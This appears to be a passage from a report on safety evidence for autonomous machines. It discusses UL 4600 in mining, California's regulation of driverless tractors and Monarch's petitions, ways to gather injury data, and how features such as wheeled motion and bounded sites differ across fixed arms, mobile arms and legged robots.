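In *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented UL 4600 to a mine-automation partnership run by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health in October 2020. Both speakers came from Edge Case Research, a firm with a commercial interest in safety cases. They argued that traditional safety engineering is necessary but not sufficient for autonomous machines. Their list of companies supporting the standard included carmakers, chipmakers, insurers and a truck-automation firm, but no mining company. UL was then planning a separate document for heavy trucks on public roads, which would have excluded trucks that never leave a mine.

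A mine operator could combine UL 4600 with ISO 17757. The mining standard already covers access control, commissioning and incident recording, and a UL 4600 safety case would explain why these measures are enough. If the safety case claims that nobody on foot enters the autonomous zone without permission, a suitable safety performance indicator (SPI) would be the number of unauthorised entries per 1,000 shifts, counted by cameras at the boundary. The operator could collect those data within weeks.

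### Driverless tractors in California

California has had to decide how much evidence a driverless tractor needs, and so far it has not accepted any. Its workplace safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls". The rule dates from the 1970s and, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving tractors.

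The state's safety standards board has rejected two petitions to change the rule. It denied the first after the safety agency, Cal/OSHA, found too little research. The second, from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor, requested an exception if the manufacturer certified that the technology had gone through suitable safety protocols, including staged testing (Cal/OSHA Standards Board, *Proposed Petition Decision*). The board denied it in June 2022 by four votes to three (Precision Farming Dealer, *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*).

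The board then told its staff to follow a field trial that Monarch was running under a temporary exemption. In November 2025 Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). An advisory committee had meanwhile met three times and found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident records don't separate them from ordinary ones. Staff set out four options:

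1. Allow only light, slow machines with low power near workers.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
3. Approve each machine before sale and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule for now.

The old rule was still in force on 31 August 2026, with no formal proposal to change it, according to The Mendocino Voice. Cal/OSHA does allow driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, which in effect means empty fields.

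Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, says labour unions want data from Californian farms, but the law forbids the operation that would produce them. He is partly right, but some evidence is available without changing the rule. Manufacturers can apply for experimental exemptions, although the process is slow and only Monarch had completed it when staff wrote their report. A tractor with a driver on board can run its detector in the background and log every person it misses. Similar machines work without a rider in Californian parks and along roadsides, where the farm rule does not apply.

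Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the committee in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that injury-free hours are only a start. Regulators also need to know what the machine encountered, how its safety functions responded and how many close calls there were. Shutske suggests pooling anonymous data by task and sensor type, such as laser scanners on tractors that till soil.

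In a vineyard pilot near Hopland, six robots of about 410 kilograms each treat vines with ultraviolet light at night across 200 acres, while a person in the field controls them. If each robot worked eight hours a night for 100 nights without injuring anybody, the 4,800 hours would support an upper limit on the injury rate of one per 1,600 hours. That limit is weak, and it would apply only to vineyards with almost nobody in them, so it would provide hardly any evidence about the same robots working among pickers during the day.

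### Which features helped, and which robots share them

Automotive concepts are easier to apply to farm, mining and warehouse vehicles because these vehicles move on wheels or tracks, can usually stop safely, and work within a bounded site, often with one operator responsible for the whole site. Other robots share only some of these features.

| Feature | Fixed arm | Arm on a mobile base | Legged robot |
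|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled motion | No, but its reach is known | Base only | No |
| Safe stop | Often, unless it holds a hazardous load | Often, with the same exception | Not if it falls without power |
| Bounded site | Yes, in a cell | Usually | In industry, but not in a home open to visitors |
| One responsible operator | Often split between integrator and user | Often split further, between two suppliers | Varies, and rarely in a home |

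**Wheeled motion** simplifies the safety analysis because most of a vehicle's serious hazards involve driving into something. Engineers can concentrate on detection range, speed and braking distance. For a fixed arm, they also have to consider the friction, weight and fragility of the objects it handles. A maker can gain part of this advantage for a mobile arm by keeping the arm folded and empty whenever the base drives. The driving hazards are then close to those of an AMR, and the arm needs its own analysis only while the base stands still. This doesn't work if the robot has to push a door open as it drives through.

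Stopping one of these vehicles does not always make it safe. A mower's blades keep turning for a moment after the wheels stop, and a truck that halts on a haul road may be in another truck's way. Site rules and ordinary brakes can deal with most of these cases, but they cannot keep a legged robot upright when it stops.

A bounded site probably helps most. A fixed arm has an advantage over any tractor here, because a fence around a few square metres is easier to maintain than one around a vineyard. But the arm loses this protection if the customer wants it to work beside people, as a driverless tractor would if a grower sent it among pickers.

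A mining company is the one operator responsible for its site, so it can change the roads, retrain the staff and stop every machine on the same day. The buyer of a robot arm may need the integrator to alter the cell and the model maker to correct the policy. A family with a legged robot at home can do little more than switch it off.
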